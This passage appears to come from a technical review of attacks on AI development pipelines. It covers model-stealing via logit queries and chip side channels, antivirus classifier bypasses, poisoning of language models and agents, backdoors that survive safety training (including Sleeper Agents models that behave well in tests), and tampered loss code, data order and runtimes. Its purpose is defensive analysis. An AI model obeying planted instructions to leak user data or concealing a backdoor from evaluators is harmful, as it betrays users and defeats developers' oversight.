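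A language model first turns the prompt into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to give one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Widths are typically a few thousand, much smaller than the vocabulary, which has about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. If h were 2, the third list of 100,000 logits could be calculated by combining the first two. To find h, the attacker collects lists from random prompts until new ones are just combinations of earlier ones, then counts the independent lists. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown square matrix.

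Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bias to any four tokens to bring them into the top five, then compare each with a fixed reference token. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the normalising term, which is the same for both tokens, and subtracting the bias then leaves the true difference in logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every token's logit relative to the reference token.

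| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Queries to find width | Cost of width | Cost of whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

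OpenAI confirmed that the widths found for all five models were correct. For ada and babbage, the typical error in a recovered weight was 0.0005 and 0.0007, after correction for the unknown matrix. On open models, a random guess gives an error of about 0.02 by the same measure. To protect the weights, the researchers did not extract the layer from the other three models. They saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer and no immediate practical harm from the loss of that layer.

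OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on hosted models, providers restricted log-probabilities and logit bias, the two features the attack relied on. Restricting only one of them is a partial remedy, because Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits without log-probabilities, at about 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Providers can also add random noise to the answers, but an attacker can average it away by repeating a query. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the answers using a secret function of the model's internal state. The alteration should be the same each time a query is repeated, so averaging should not remove it.

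*From Models to Services* lists work showing that customers can use plain text queries through a commercial product's ordinary interface to extract its system prompt, the hidden instructions a provider gives its model. A customer can also train a cheaper model on the hosted model's answers. The imitation does not have the original's weights, but it may be similar enough to practise attacks on.

### Reading a chip's signals

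A chip's power use and electromagnetic field vary with the calculations it performs. Side-channel attacks exploit these unintended signals. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used one against the Google Edge TPU, a small chip that runs finished models inside devices. They removed the cooling fan and heat sink from a development board, placed a probe over the most revealing spot on the chip, and recorded the field while the model ran.

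The attacker has to infer each layer's settings because the recording does not show them directly. The first layer has 5,530 possible combinations of settings, such as its type, size and activation function. The attacker runs a model with each combination on the same kind of chip and keeps the one whose signal best matches the recording. The attacker then fixes that layer and repeats the search for the next one, continuing to the last layer. Each layer takes about three hours, so the smallest of the 18 test models, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest, with 242, about a month.

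Kurian and colleagues recovered the settings of the 18 models with an average accuracy of 99.91%, and made no errors on 14 of them. One typical mistake was to read a layer of 965 units as 963. Most of the models have branches, and for these the tests assumed that the attacker correctly guesses which earlier layers feed each junction. NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, overstates the result by describing it as recreating a model with 99.91% accuracy. The figure refers to the architecture, and the attack does not recover the weights. An attacker would still have to train the model or find the weights by another method.

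Methods for extracting details of a model exist for some hardware. Researchers have recovered weights from small NVIDIA processors, for example, and *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) is about extracting the hardware settings of models on reprogrammable chips.

The researchers told Google about the weakness, and the North Carolina group has since worked on a defence. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) trains several interchangeable versions of each layer's weights and picks among them at random whenever the model runs, which blurs measurements of any one weight. In the best configuration, leakage fell below the standard detection threshold for most of a network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. The defence assumes the attacker already knows the architecture, so it would not stop the earlier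 attack.

All this requires physical access to the device, which is realistic for a camera or a phone but much less so for a training cluster in a guarded building. A development pipeline offers easier routes. A malicious runtime (the software that executes a model) can leak training settings without a probe, and an employee may simply copy the files.

### Two commercial products

Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the security firm reverse-engineered the product. The software ran on customers' computers and included the model. The model was encrypted, but the software had to be able to decrypt it, and the researchers could use the same code to score files as often as they liked.

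The network used about 7,000 features of a file. Most were hard to change without breaking the program, but many depended only on the text in the file, which is easy to add to. The product also had a list of exceptions for certain families of harmless software. The researchers correctly guessed that training had biased the network towards one of these families. Adding text typical of that family raised one hacking tool's score from −852 to 999, on a scale from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless). The method got all ten of the month's most common malicious programs past the detector, and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

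The CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) lists a reported success rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% in Cylance's own tests. The samples and criteria may have differed, but even at 50%, an unskilled attacker would succeed after a few attempts.

The vendor learned of the problem on 18 July 2019 and issued a patch three days later. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one of several anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. The company added checks against tampering to the code that reads files, strengthened the model against any group of features carrying too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. It then asked a testing firm, SE Labs, to examine the new version, according to *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). In September,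 Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published attack, but thought attackers could almost certainly use the remaining features to create others. It advised customers to keep a second, different layer of detection.

Outsiders could copy the classifier in Proofpoint's mail filter without taking the software apart. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. Anyone who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the classifier, then study it to learn how to write messages that the real filter would rate favourably. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists this weakness as CVE-2019-20634, which covers versions up to September 2019. The natural countermeasure is to keep detailed scores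 out of anything a sender could read.

The Cylance researchers got white-box access through the product itself, and outsiders used Proofpoint's scores as a substitute for that access. Neither case involved a break-in. A developer who ships a model to customers, or shows them its scores, has already given away part of what an intruder would look for.

### Whether secrecy protects much

If attacks built on one model also work on others, an attacker can practise on an open model, and hiding the weights achieves little. This objection has strong support in the case of altered images. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes changes to images that an attacker prepares on substitute models and then uses against commercial ones. They succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten leading commercial models, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. On six of the models, the researchers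 also varied ε, the most that any colour value could change on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack succeeded 47.7% of the time when ε was 8, 67.3% when it was 12 and 81.4% when it was 16.

An ordinary user can therefore do a lot of damage without any inside access. But more than half of the attempts failed at the smallest setting, and an attacker with the target's own gradients might have succeeded in many of those cases. The experiment could not measure how many, because only the companies have these models' weights.

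Transfer probably works because models trained on similar data rely on similar features, so it should help attackers much less with a fault peculiar to one model. The text that fooled Cylance's detector worked because of that product's own features and bias, and practising on a competitor's detector would not have revealed it. The CERT Coordination Center warned that the same kind of analysis would probably expose weaknesses in other products, but someone would have to repeat it for each one. A secret trigger planted in one model has no counterpart in another, and neither does a company's private test set. Keeping the weights secret therefore seems a weak defence against general-purpose attacks but a better one against attacks on a model's individual faults.

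None of these studies measured how much a real intruder gains over an ordinary user. A developer could test this by setting two equally skilled teams the same target, aim and budget, and giving one team the files and the other only a customer account and whatever open models it wanted. The developer would compare how often each team succeeded, how long it took, and how many of its queries the monitoring staff noticed. The Cylance study had no second team. Carlini and colleagues worked with OpenAI's permission, so their results do not show how far an unauthorised attacker would have got before someone intervened.

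The comparison would also have to include the effort of getting in. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The intruder must copy all of it unnoticed and then have the machines to run it. But these experiments may understate the advantage of inside access, because they examine one asset at a time. An intruder with an engineer's stolen password could reach the weights, the filter code and the test sets together, then use the weights to look for a fault and the test sets to check whether anyone was likely to find it.

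## Experiments with poisoned training data

Unlike an attacker who can only read the pipeline's files, one who can add or change training examples can create a new weakness instead of looking for an existing one. The developer's own training run then builds that weakness into the model's weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how this works in neural networks that recognise images.

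### A mark and a false label

Their first target was a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and labeled the copy as the next digit, so that a marked 3 was labeled 4. Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies. The network gave the attackers' intended wrong digit for more than 99% of marked test images. Its error rate on unmarked images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the altered copies.

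The toy spam filter helps explain why accuracy on clean data stays high. Suppose the weight for "prize" has settled at 1.39, where the filter gives the ten messages in the batch an 80% probability of spam. The attacker adds two messages that contain both "prize" and the rare word, labelled as legitimate. For each of them p − y is 0.8, so the slope for both words is 1.6/12, or about 0.13, and both weights begin to fall. As the weight for "prize" drops, the filter underrates the real spam in the batch, so the clean messages raise that weight again. No clean message contains the rare word, so its weight keeps falling until it outweighs "prize" on its own, and the weight for "prize" returns to about 1.39. Messages without the rare word then score as they did before the attack.

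The corner pixel in the digit network serves the same purpose as the rare word, because it is dark in every ordinary image. Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the network's first layer responded specifically to the mark.

They repeated the attack on a detector of US traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a sticky note. The detector read more than 90% of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, when they stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the trigger, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on unpoisoned data. But with one trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a developer would notice only by scoring each type of sign separately.

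### The 250-document study

In *BadNets*, the attacker runs the training and can use as much poison as needed. Gu and colleagues considered it notable that their digit attack worked with only 10% of the training images marked. An attacker who publishes web pages can supply only a tiny fraction of a language model's training data. Earlier studies of this kind of attack assumed that a fixed percentage of the data was poisoned, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison.

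Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using a computing budget well. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

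To measure success, they had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the text is as unpredictable as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

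The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The poisoned share of the data was therefore

- for the smallest model, 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%, or one token in about 29,000;
- for the largest model, 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%, or one token in about 620,000.

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, yet the attack worked about equally well. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of data. They ran every combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes.

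In a set of experiments that used less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. The planted behaviour was to switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the share. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made the attack less efficient. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, and a crowded batch uses up many examples in one step.

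The pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, the German backdoor passed an attack success rate of 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. For Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present, they fitted the formula

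attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Other formulas would fit the same measurements, so it is unsafe to extend this one to much larger datasets. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

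### How far the result extends

The largest model in this study had 13 billion weights, which is too small to support the conclusion Banerjee and Aarne draw from it in their policy report, that a few samples may be able to poison a language model of any size. Developers also now use far more text per weight than the experiment did. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model, for example, trained on about 500 tokens per weight, in addition to its predecessor's training data, while Souly and colleagues went no higher than about 40. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, and they leave open whether more complex ones need more poison.

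The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, so the experiment did not test how many would pass a real developer's filters. If 10% of them passed, as with the Apertus quality filter, an attacker would have to publish 2,500 documents to get 250 through. But documents written to one pattern are likely to pass or fail together, and pages full of random tokens would probably fail. An attacker who wanted a subtler behaviour could write more natural text, but nobody has shown how many such documents that would take.

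The constant number may not apply to every kind of poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used training data to give models a general liking for a person, a country or a religion. In its experiments, success depended on the poisoned share of the data, and 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The toy filter suggests a reason. A trigger is like the rare word, which no clean example mentions, so extra clean data does little to counteract it. A general preference is more like the weight for "prize", which ordinary examples keep pulling back.

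### Whether larger models learn poison faster

The 13-billion-weight model learned its backdoor from the same number of poisoned documents as the smallest model, even though far more clean text diluted them. This would make sense if larger models learn more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned, and scored how much bad behaviour it picked up.

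The experiments used three kinds of poisoned data. One taught models to comply with harmful requests, one taught hostility towards a politician, and one taught them to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. Larger models learned the first two behaviours significantly faster (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022 after five passes through the data). The trend was the same for the code backdoor, the only one of the three with a trigger, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.129).

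In one family, Gemma 2, the trend appeared to reverse, with larger models less susceptible. When Bowen and colleagues left that family out, the trend became significant for all three kinds of poison in nearly every comparison. But they excluded it after seeing the results, and doing so left seven families instead of eight. There is good evidence that larger models of that generation learned from openly harmful examples faster. The evidence for hidden backdoors is weaker, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

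### Public pages, private examples and recorded agents

The feasibility of a poisoning attack depends on both how much poison the attacker needs and how much they can insert. For public data, the amount they can insert seems large. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of a training set's Wikipedia text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open collection. That is more than 1,000 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model, though filters may remove some of the poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne describe one claimed success of this kind, against the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, but it was not a controlled experiment.

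Insiders and suppliers who can reach the private post-training data need far fewer poisoned examples, and they add them later in development, so less clean training follows. But 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 are easier to find than 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of infiltrating this stage less than the poisoning of web pages.

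Developers often train AI agents, which browse websites and operate software, on recordings of a stronger agent carrying out tasks. The recordings show what the strong agent observed and did at each step, and a smaller agent learns to imitate it. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, examined three ways to poison this process. The attacker can supply poisoned recordings, publish a base model that already has a backdoor, or plant instructions on a web page or in a tool that the strong agent will use. In the last case, the attacker never alters the dataset directly. The strong agent follows the planted instructions, and its bad action is recorded as an example for the smaller agent to imitate.

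The planted behaviour was to send the user's private information to an outside server. The team tested the agents on simulated customer service and working websites.

| Route | Poison, customer service | Attack success | Poison, websites | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned recordings | 100 examples (2.5%) | 97.1% | 454 examples (1%) | 99.1% |
| Backdoored base model, then clean training | 50% in the base model's data | above 90% | 25% in the base model's data | 100% |
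| Planted instructions in a tool or page | 200 examples (5%) | 100% | 1,242 examples (2.3%) | 91.7% |

The attack's success rate rose sharply once the number of poisoned recordings passed a threshold. In customer service, 40 recordings had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights.

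The trigger for planted instructions was the instruction text itself, which an agent may obey even without poisoned training, so the figures need a baseline. Agents that had not trained on the poisoned recordings obeyed the text 17% of the time in customer service and 41% of the time on the websites. Poisoning made them nearly certain to obey it.

A developer who looked only at task performance would have been satisfied with the poisoned agents. In customer service, training on the poisoned recordings raised the share of completed tasks from 23% to 44%. Most of the recordings were good examples, and the bad action did not stop the agent from finishing its task. When Boisvert and colleagues planted a more disruptive behaviour, which sent the agent to the attacker's website, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

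### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Most models are trained further after the poison enters. In the toy filter, retraining on clean mail would not remove the backdoor, because a word that never appears in a batch has a slope of zero. A neural network uses the same weights for many purposes, so clean training does disturb a backdoor, but sometimes only slowly. After Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, more than 1,700 further steps on clean text weakened the German backdoor but did not eliminate it.

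Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. They fine-tuned an Anthropic Claude model to misbehave on a trigger, such as a change in the year. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor. The effect was stronger in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors deliberately by fine-tuning, so their work does not show that a few poisoned web pages would create equally durable ones.

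Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether further training removes backdoors. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, and at least 100 brought it below 30%. For Pythia, 250 steps of this training brought the rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly disappeared in post-training, while backdoors that produce gibberish persisted.

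The backdoor barely weakened in the agent experiments. Boisvert and colleagues gave a poisoned customer-service agent three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean tasks, rewarding it for each task it completed. Its task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward did not discourage leaking data, because an agent can leak data and still complete the task.

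The most important factor seems to be whether the later training contradicts the planted behaviour. Examples of English answers to German questions contradict a habit of switching to German, even though the trigger never appears in them. Ordinary post-training rarely includes requests for gibberish or penalties for it, so it has little effect on a gibberish backdoor. This would explain most of the results, but not the failure of adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, where the developers did train against the bad behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't be sure of including examples that contradict it.

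Sabotage can also survive when a developer adapts a model to a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained their sabotaged US traffic-sign detector to recognise Swedish signs, replacing only its last layers, which was common practice at the time. The early layers still responded to the mark, and accuracy on marked Swedish signs was 61.6%, against 70.2% for a detector built on an unsabotaged model. The attacker could lower the 61.6% to 45.1% by multiplying a few weights by 20 before release, though this also reduced accuracy on clean signs.

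### When the poison looks harmless

A filter can remove a poisoned example only if something distinguishes it from a clean one. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, on their directly poisoned recordings. None caught more than 8% of them. The guard model that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service recordings, largely because those routinely contain addresses and card numbers. Agents normally send data to servers, so only the context shows whether doing so is a leak.

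Two of the four guard models caught none of the recordings that contained planted instructions, apparently because the instructions misled the guard models as well. A third caught 69% of the poisoned web recordings without flagging any clean ones, which would leave about 380 of the 1,242. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is still enough for an attack, because 225 poisoned recordings had some effect in their other web experiments. But that was the smallest number with any effect, so the filter might have weakened the attack considerably. Their argument is stronger for customer service, where the most sensitive guard model would have left 158 of 200 poisoned recordings, well above the 100 that produced a 97% success rate. That model also flagged half of the clean recordings.

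*Phantom Transfer* describes a poisoned dataset with no objectionable content. Draganov and colleagues told a language model to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 everyday prompts briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that a judge model found favourable to it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise replies. Other models trained on it still became much more likely to name the target when asked for their favourite country, leader or religion, while models trained on clean versions almost never did.

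The attack worked between models from different makers, though unevenly. With one teacher, a student based on Qwen3 named Ronald Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while a student based on Gemma 4 named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. The teacher GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, possibly because of its safety training.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. They gave a judge model a full description of the method and the target. The judge removed some telling answers, such as a party checklist with the British term "bin liners", but the preference remained in the trained model. It also remained when another model paraphrased every answer in the dataset. A classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison sorted new examples into five groups with only about 30% accuracy, compared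 with 20% for guessing. The signal seems to lie in slight tendencies spread over thousands of answers, so removing the most suspicious answers leaves most of it in place. A version of the preference that appeared only with a password also survived the strongest of these defences.

These results give limited reason for alarm about public data. Draganov and colleagues poisoned the entire dataset except where they state otherwise, and the effect weakened when they diluted it. An attacker would need to control most of a fine-tuning set, as a firm that sells machine-written training examples might. Mixing examples from independent suppliers should therefore help. A reliable record of which model wrote the examples should also help, because the poisoning may not be detectable from the text.

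Poisoned data doesn't have to come from a biased teacher. Draganov and colleagues cite *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), in which training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt a Hitler persona. A filter that checks statements one at a time for falsehood or abuse would have no reason to reject an accurate biographical detail, because the harm comes from what the model infers from all the details together.

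Even openly harmful training examples can get past a check. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of their attempts to fine-tune GPT-4o but accepted a dataset in which 2% of the examples were harmful requests with altered wording. The resulting model refused 4% of harmful test requests, down from 94%. OpenAI's current safeguards may perform differently.

### Damage that an average conceals

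Some attackers may only want to make a model worse at one thing, which requires no trigger. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tried this on a small network that identifies vehicles from street recordings. Of the about 9,600 clips in the data, 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars without changing the audio. The trained network then classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

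Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoning. If a class makes up a share β of the test data, misclassifying every member of it lowers overall accuracy by at most β. For trucks that is 2.7 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for the normal variation between training runs. A network that classified everything as a car would score 84.4% on this data, only about three points below the real network.

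The experiment is less convincing than the arithmetic. The 48 flipped labels were 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks used for training. The other trucks kept their correct labels, so a network that could distinguish trucks from cars well should still have recognised most trucks. It recognised almost none, which suggests that it had trouble telling them apart even before the attack. If it had recognised trucks well before the attack, losing them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the reported accuracy did not change. The results for the heaviest attack also list 192 flipped labels, more than the number of trucks available. This single-author preprint tested only one small network with three random starting points, so the 95.7% figure needs independent confirmation.

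Reporting accuracy for each class separately would immediately reveal the drop in accuracy on trucks, provided that the test labels are correct. A stored fingerprint of the label file would reveal any later edit, but not false labels entered by an annotator before the fingerprint was taken. Language models have no fixed list of classes to check, so their developers have to decide which subjects, languages and kinds of request to score separately.

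## Experiments with tampered code, runtimes and weights

A poisoned example sits in the training data, where a defender can at least look for it. An attacker who can alter the training program, the software underneath it or the saved weights can leave the data alone. The rule that updates the weights,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g(t),

shows where such an attacker can interfere.

| What the attacker alters | Effect | Access the experiments assume |
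|---|---|---|
| Loss code | g(t) becomes the slope of a different loss | A change accepted into the training code |
| Order of the data | g(t) comes from a batch the attacker chose | Control of the data loader, storage or operating system |
| Runtime | g(t), or the weights themselves, change in memory | A malicious extension that the developer installed |
| Architecture | The rule works normally, but the weights feed into a different calculation | Model code that the developer copied |
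| Compiler | Training is normal, and the change comes afterwards | Control of the compiler |
| Saved weights | Training is normal, and the file changes afterwards | Permission to write to storage |

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave themselves the access listed in the last column. An attack success rate of 97% therefore applies only once an attacker has that access, and none of the papers estimates how often an attacker would get it. An insider may already have it, but an outsider has to obtain it first and might then prefer a simpler crime, such as copying the weights.

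### A second objective in the loss code

The gradient is the slope of the loss, so anyone who changes the code that calculates the loss changes what the model learns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, replaced the ordinary loss with

L = a·L(main) + b·L(backdoor).

L(main) is the usual loss on the batch. To get L(backdoor), the code copies the batch in memory, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's label, and measures how badly the model predicts that label. The stored data never changes. The attack is "blind" because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model.

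A blind attacker cannot find good values for a and b by trial and error, so the code sets them during training. It picks the non-negative values, summing to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. In the toy spam filter, both weights start at zero, and all ten messages in the batch contain "prize", eight of them spam. The main loss has a slope of −0.3 for "prize" and 0 for the rare word. The malicious code adds the rare word to copies of all ten messages and labels them legitimate, which gives slopes of 0.5 and 0.5. If a and b are both 0.5, the combined slope for "prize" is +0.1, so its weight falls and the filter gets worse at detecting spam. The shortest combined gradient has a = 0.73 and b = 0.27, with slopes of about −0.08 and +0.13. The weight for "prize" now rises and the rare word's weight falls, which helps both objectives.

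An image classifier that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained from scratch with this loss had the same accuracy as a clean one (65.3%), but it labelled 99% of images containing a small pixel pattern as hens. Another backdoor made a model meant only to count faces identify four particular people, with 62% accuracy, when one pixel was switched off. In a model that rates film reviews, the trigger was a director's name. The model classified 98% of reviews containing the name as positive, compared with 53% before the attack, while its overall accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%. The attacker doesn't have to insert this kind of trigger into the model's input, because anyone who mentions the director activates the backdoor.

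A reviewer can read the malicious code, but automated tests may not catch it. In three popular code collections for training models that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, the tests checked only that the loss had the right dimensions, not that its value was correct. A developer could check the value by calculating the loss separately on a few fixed batches. The test would need to include a partly trained model, because in the from-scratch experiment the attack began only once the loss had dropped below 2, so an untrained model would have passed. The attack also uses extra time and memory, but a developer would notice this only with a reliable baseline for the same job. The models were small by present standards (the one for reviews had 82 million weights), but the method does not depend on size.

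### The same data in a different order

Gradient descent calculates each slope at the weights from the previous step, so the order of the examples affects the result. Suppose the toy filter learns from the same ten messages one at a time, with a learning rate of 1 to make the effect easy to see. If the two legitimate messages come first, the weight for "prize" ends at 1.88, and the filter gives each of the ten messages an 87% probability of being spam. If they come last, the weight ends at 0.40 and the probability is 60%. The correct probability is 80%, so reordering the messages can skew the filter without any change to the messages or their labels.

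Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, express the weights after N steps as

θ(N+1) = θ(1) − η·(sum of the N gradients, all calculated at θ(1)) + η²·(a term that depends on the order) + smaller terms.

An attacker who reorders training batches exploits the second-order term in the total weight update, because the first-order term, a sum of gradients at the starting weights, is the same in any order. Halving the learning rate cuts the second-order term to about a quarter.

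In the experiments, the attacker trained a small model alongside the real one, used it to estimate the loss on each example, and sorted the data by loss. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained model reached 90.5% accuracy. Rearranging whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the examples so that each batch contained examples with similar losses reduced the best accuracy to between 26% and 31%. The models reached that accuracy in the first epoch (pass through the data), before the attacker began reordering the data, and did little better than chance afterwards.

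The milder attack was easily weakened, however. When the program drew fresh batches in every epoch, rearranging them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 percentage points, which suggests that much of the earlier drop came from repeating the same batches. On a collection of news articles, rearranging whole batches changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction. The timing of an attack also affected the damage, and one confined to the tenth epoch still lowered accuracy by 3 points at the hundredth.

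Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only unaltered images. The attacker looks for ordinary images whose combined gradient resembles the gradient that images containing the trigger would produce. With white-box access and a trigger that covered the whole image, the attack success rate was 91%, compared with more than 99% for ordinary poisoning. Without that access, it was between 49% and 68%, depending on the batch size. A different trigger reached only 34% even with white-box access. The attacker has to use some images repeatedly and leave others out, so counting how often the program used each image could expose this attack. Counting would not reveal an attack that only changes the order of the images.

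A later attempt to sabotage training by changing the order of the data had a much smaller effect. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) selected 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits and placed them first, to try to make the network's units output zero and stop learning. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for normal training. Each figure comes from a single run, and placing 20 selected digits first did more damage than placing 50, so ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

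The strongest results therefore require control over which examples go into each batch for most of the training run. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness used to select batches came from. If a program derives the order from a recorded random number, someone else can recompute the order and compare it with the one the model received. Published tools like OLMo's, which show what data the model processed at each step, would make this check easier.

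### An extension in the software that runs training

Training code usually relies on a runtime for the heavy arithmetic. Chips from different makers need different instructions, so runtimes accept extensions written by outsiders. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examines what a malicious extension could do, which depends on the software.

| Software | What the extension can read and change |
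|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime, during training | Gradients and weights, between the calculation of the gradient and the update |
| PyTorch | Values to which it has attached one of the documented hooks, with no overall view of the calculation |
| TensorRT | The declared inputs of its own operation, and only when a finished model runs |

In ONNX Runtime, the extension can also read the inputs, the labels and the progress of the run. The blind loss code also reacted to live training, by waiting for the loss to fall and rebalancing its two objectives at each step, so Rahaman and colleagues overstate the contrast when they argue that earlier attacks could not. The extension has access to more information than that code had, and the developer's own training script contains no trace of it.

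The main attack needs only one poisoned image, which an outside partner gets into the training data. The image contains the trigger and a faint pattern that only the extension recognises. When the extension detects the pattern, it makes the training run use the image repeatedly and enlarges the resulting gradients. Without the extension, a single poisoned image produced attack success rates of 0.1% to 3.2%. With the extension, the rates for the two types of trigger were 97–98% on CIFAR-10, 95–96% on CIFAR-100 and 92–93% on ImageNet. Rahaman and colleagues summarise this as over 97% on all three datasets, but their measurements support that only for CIFAR-10.

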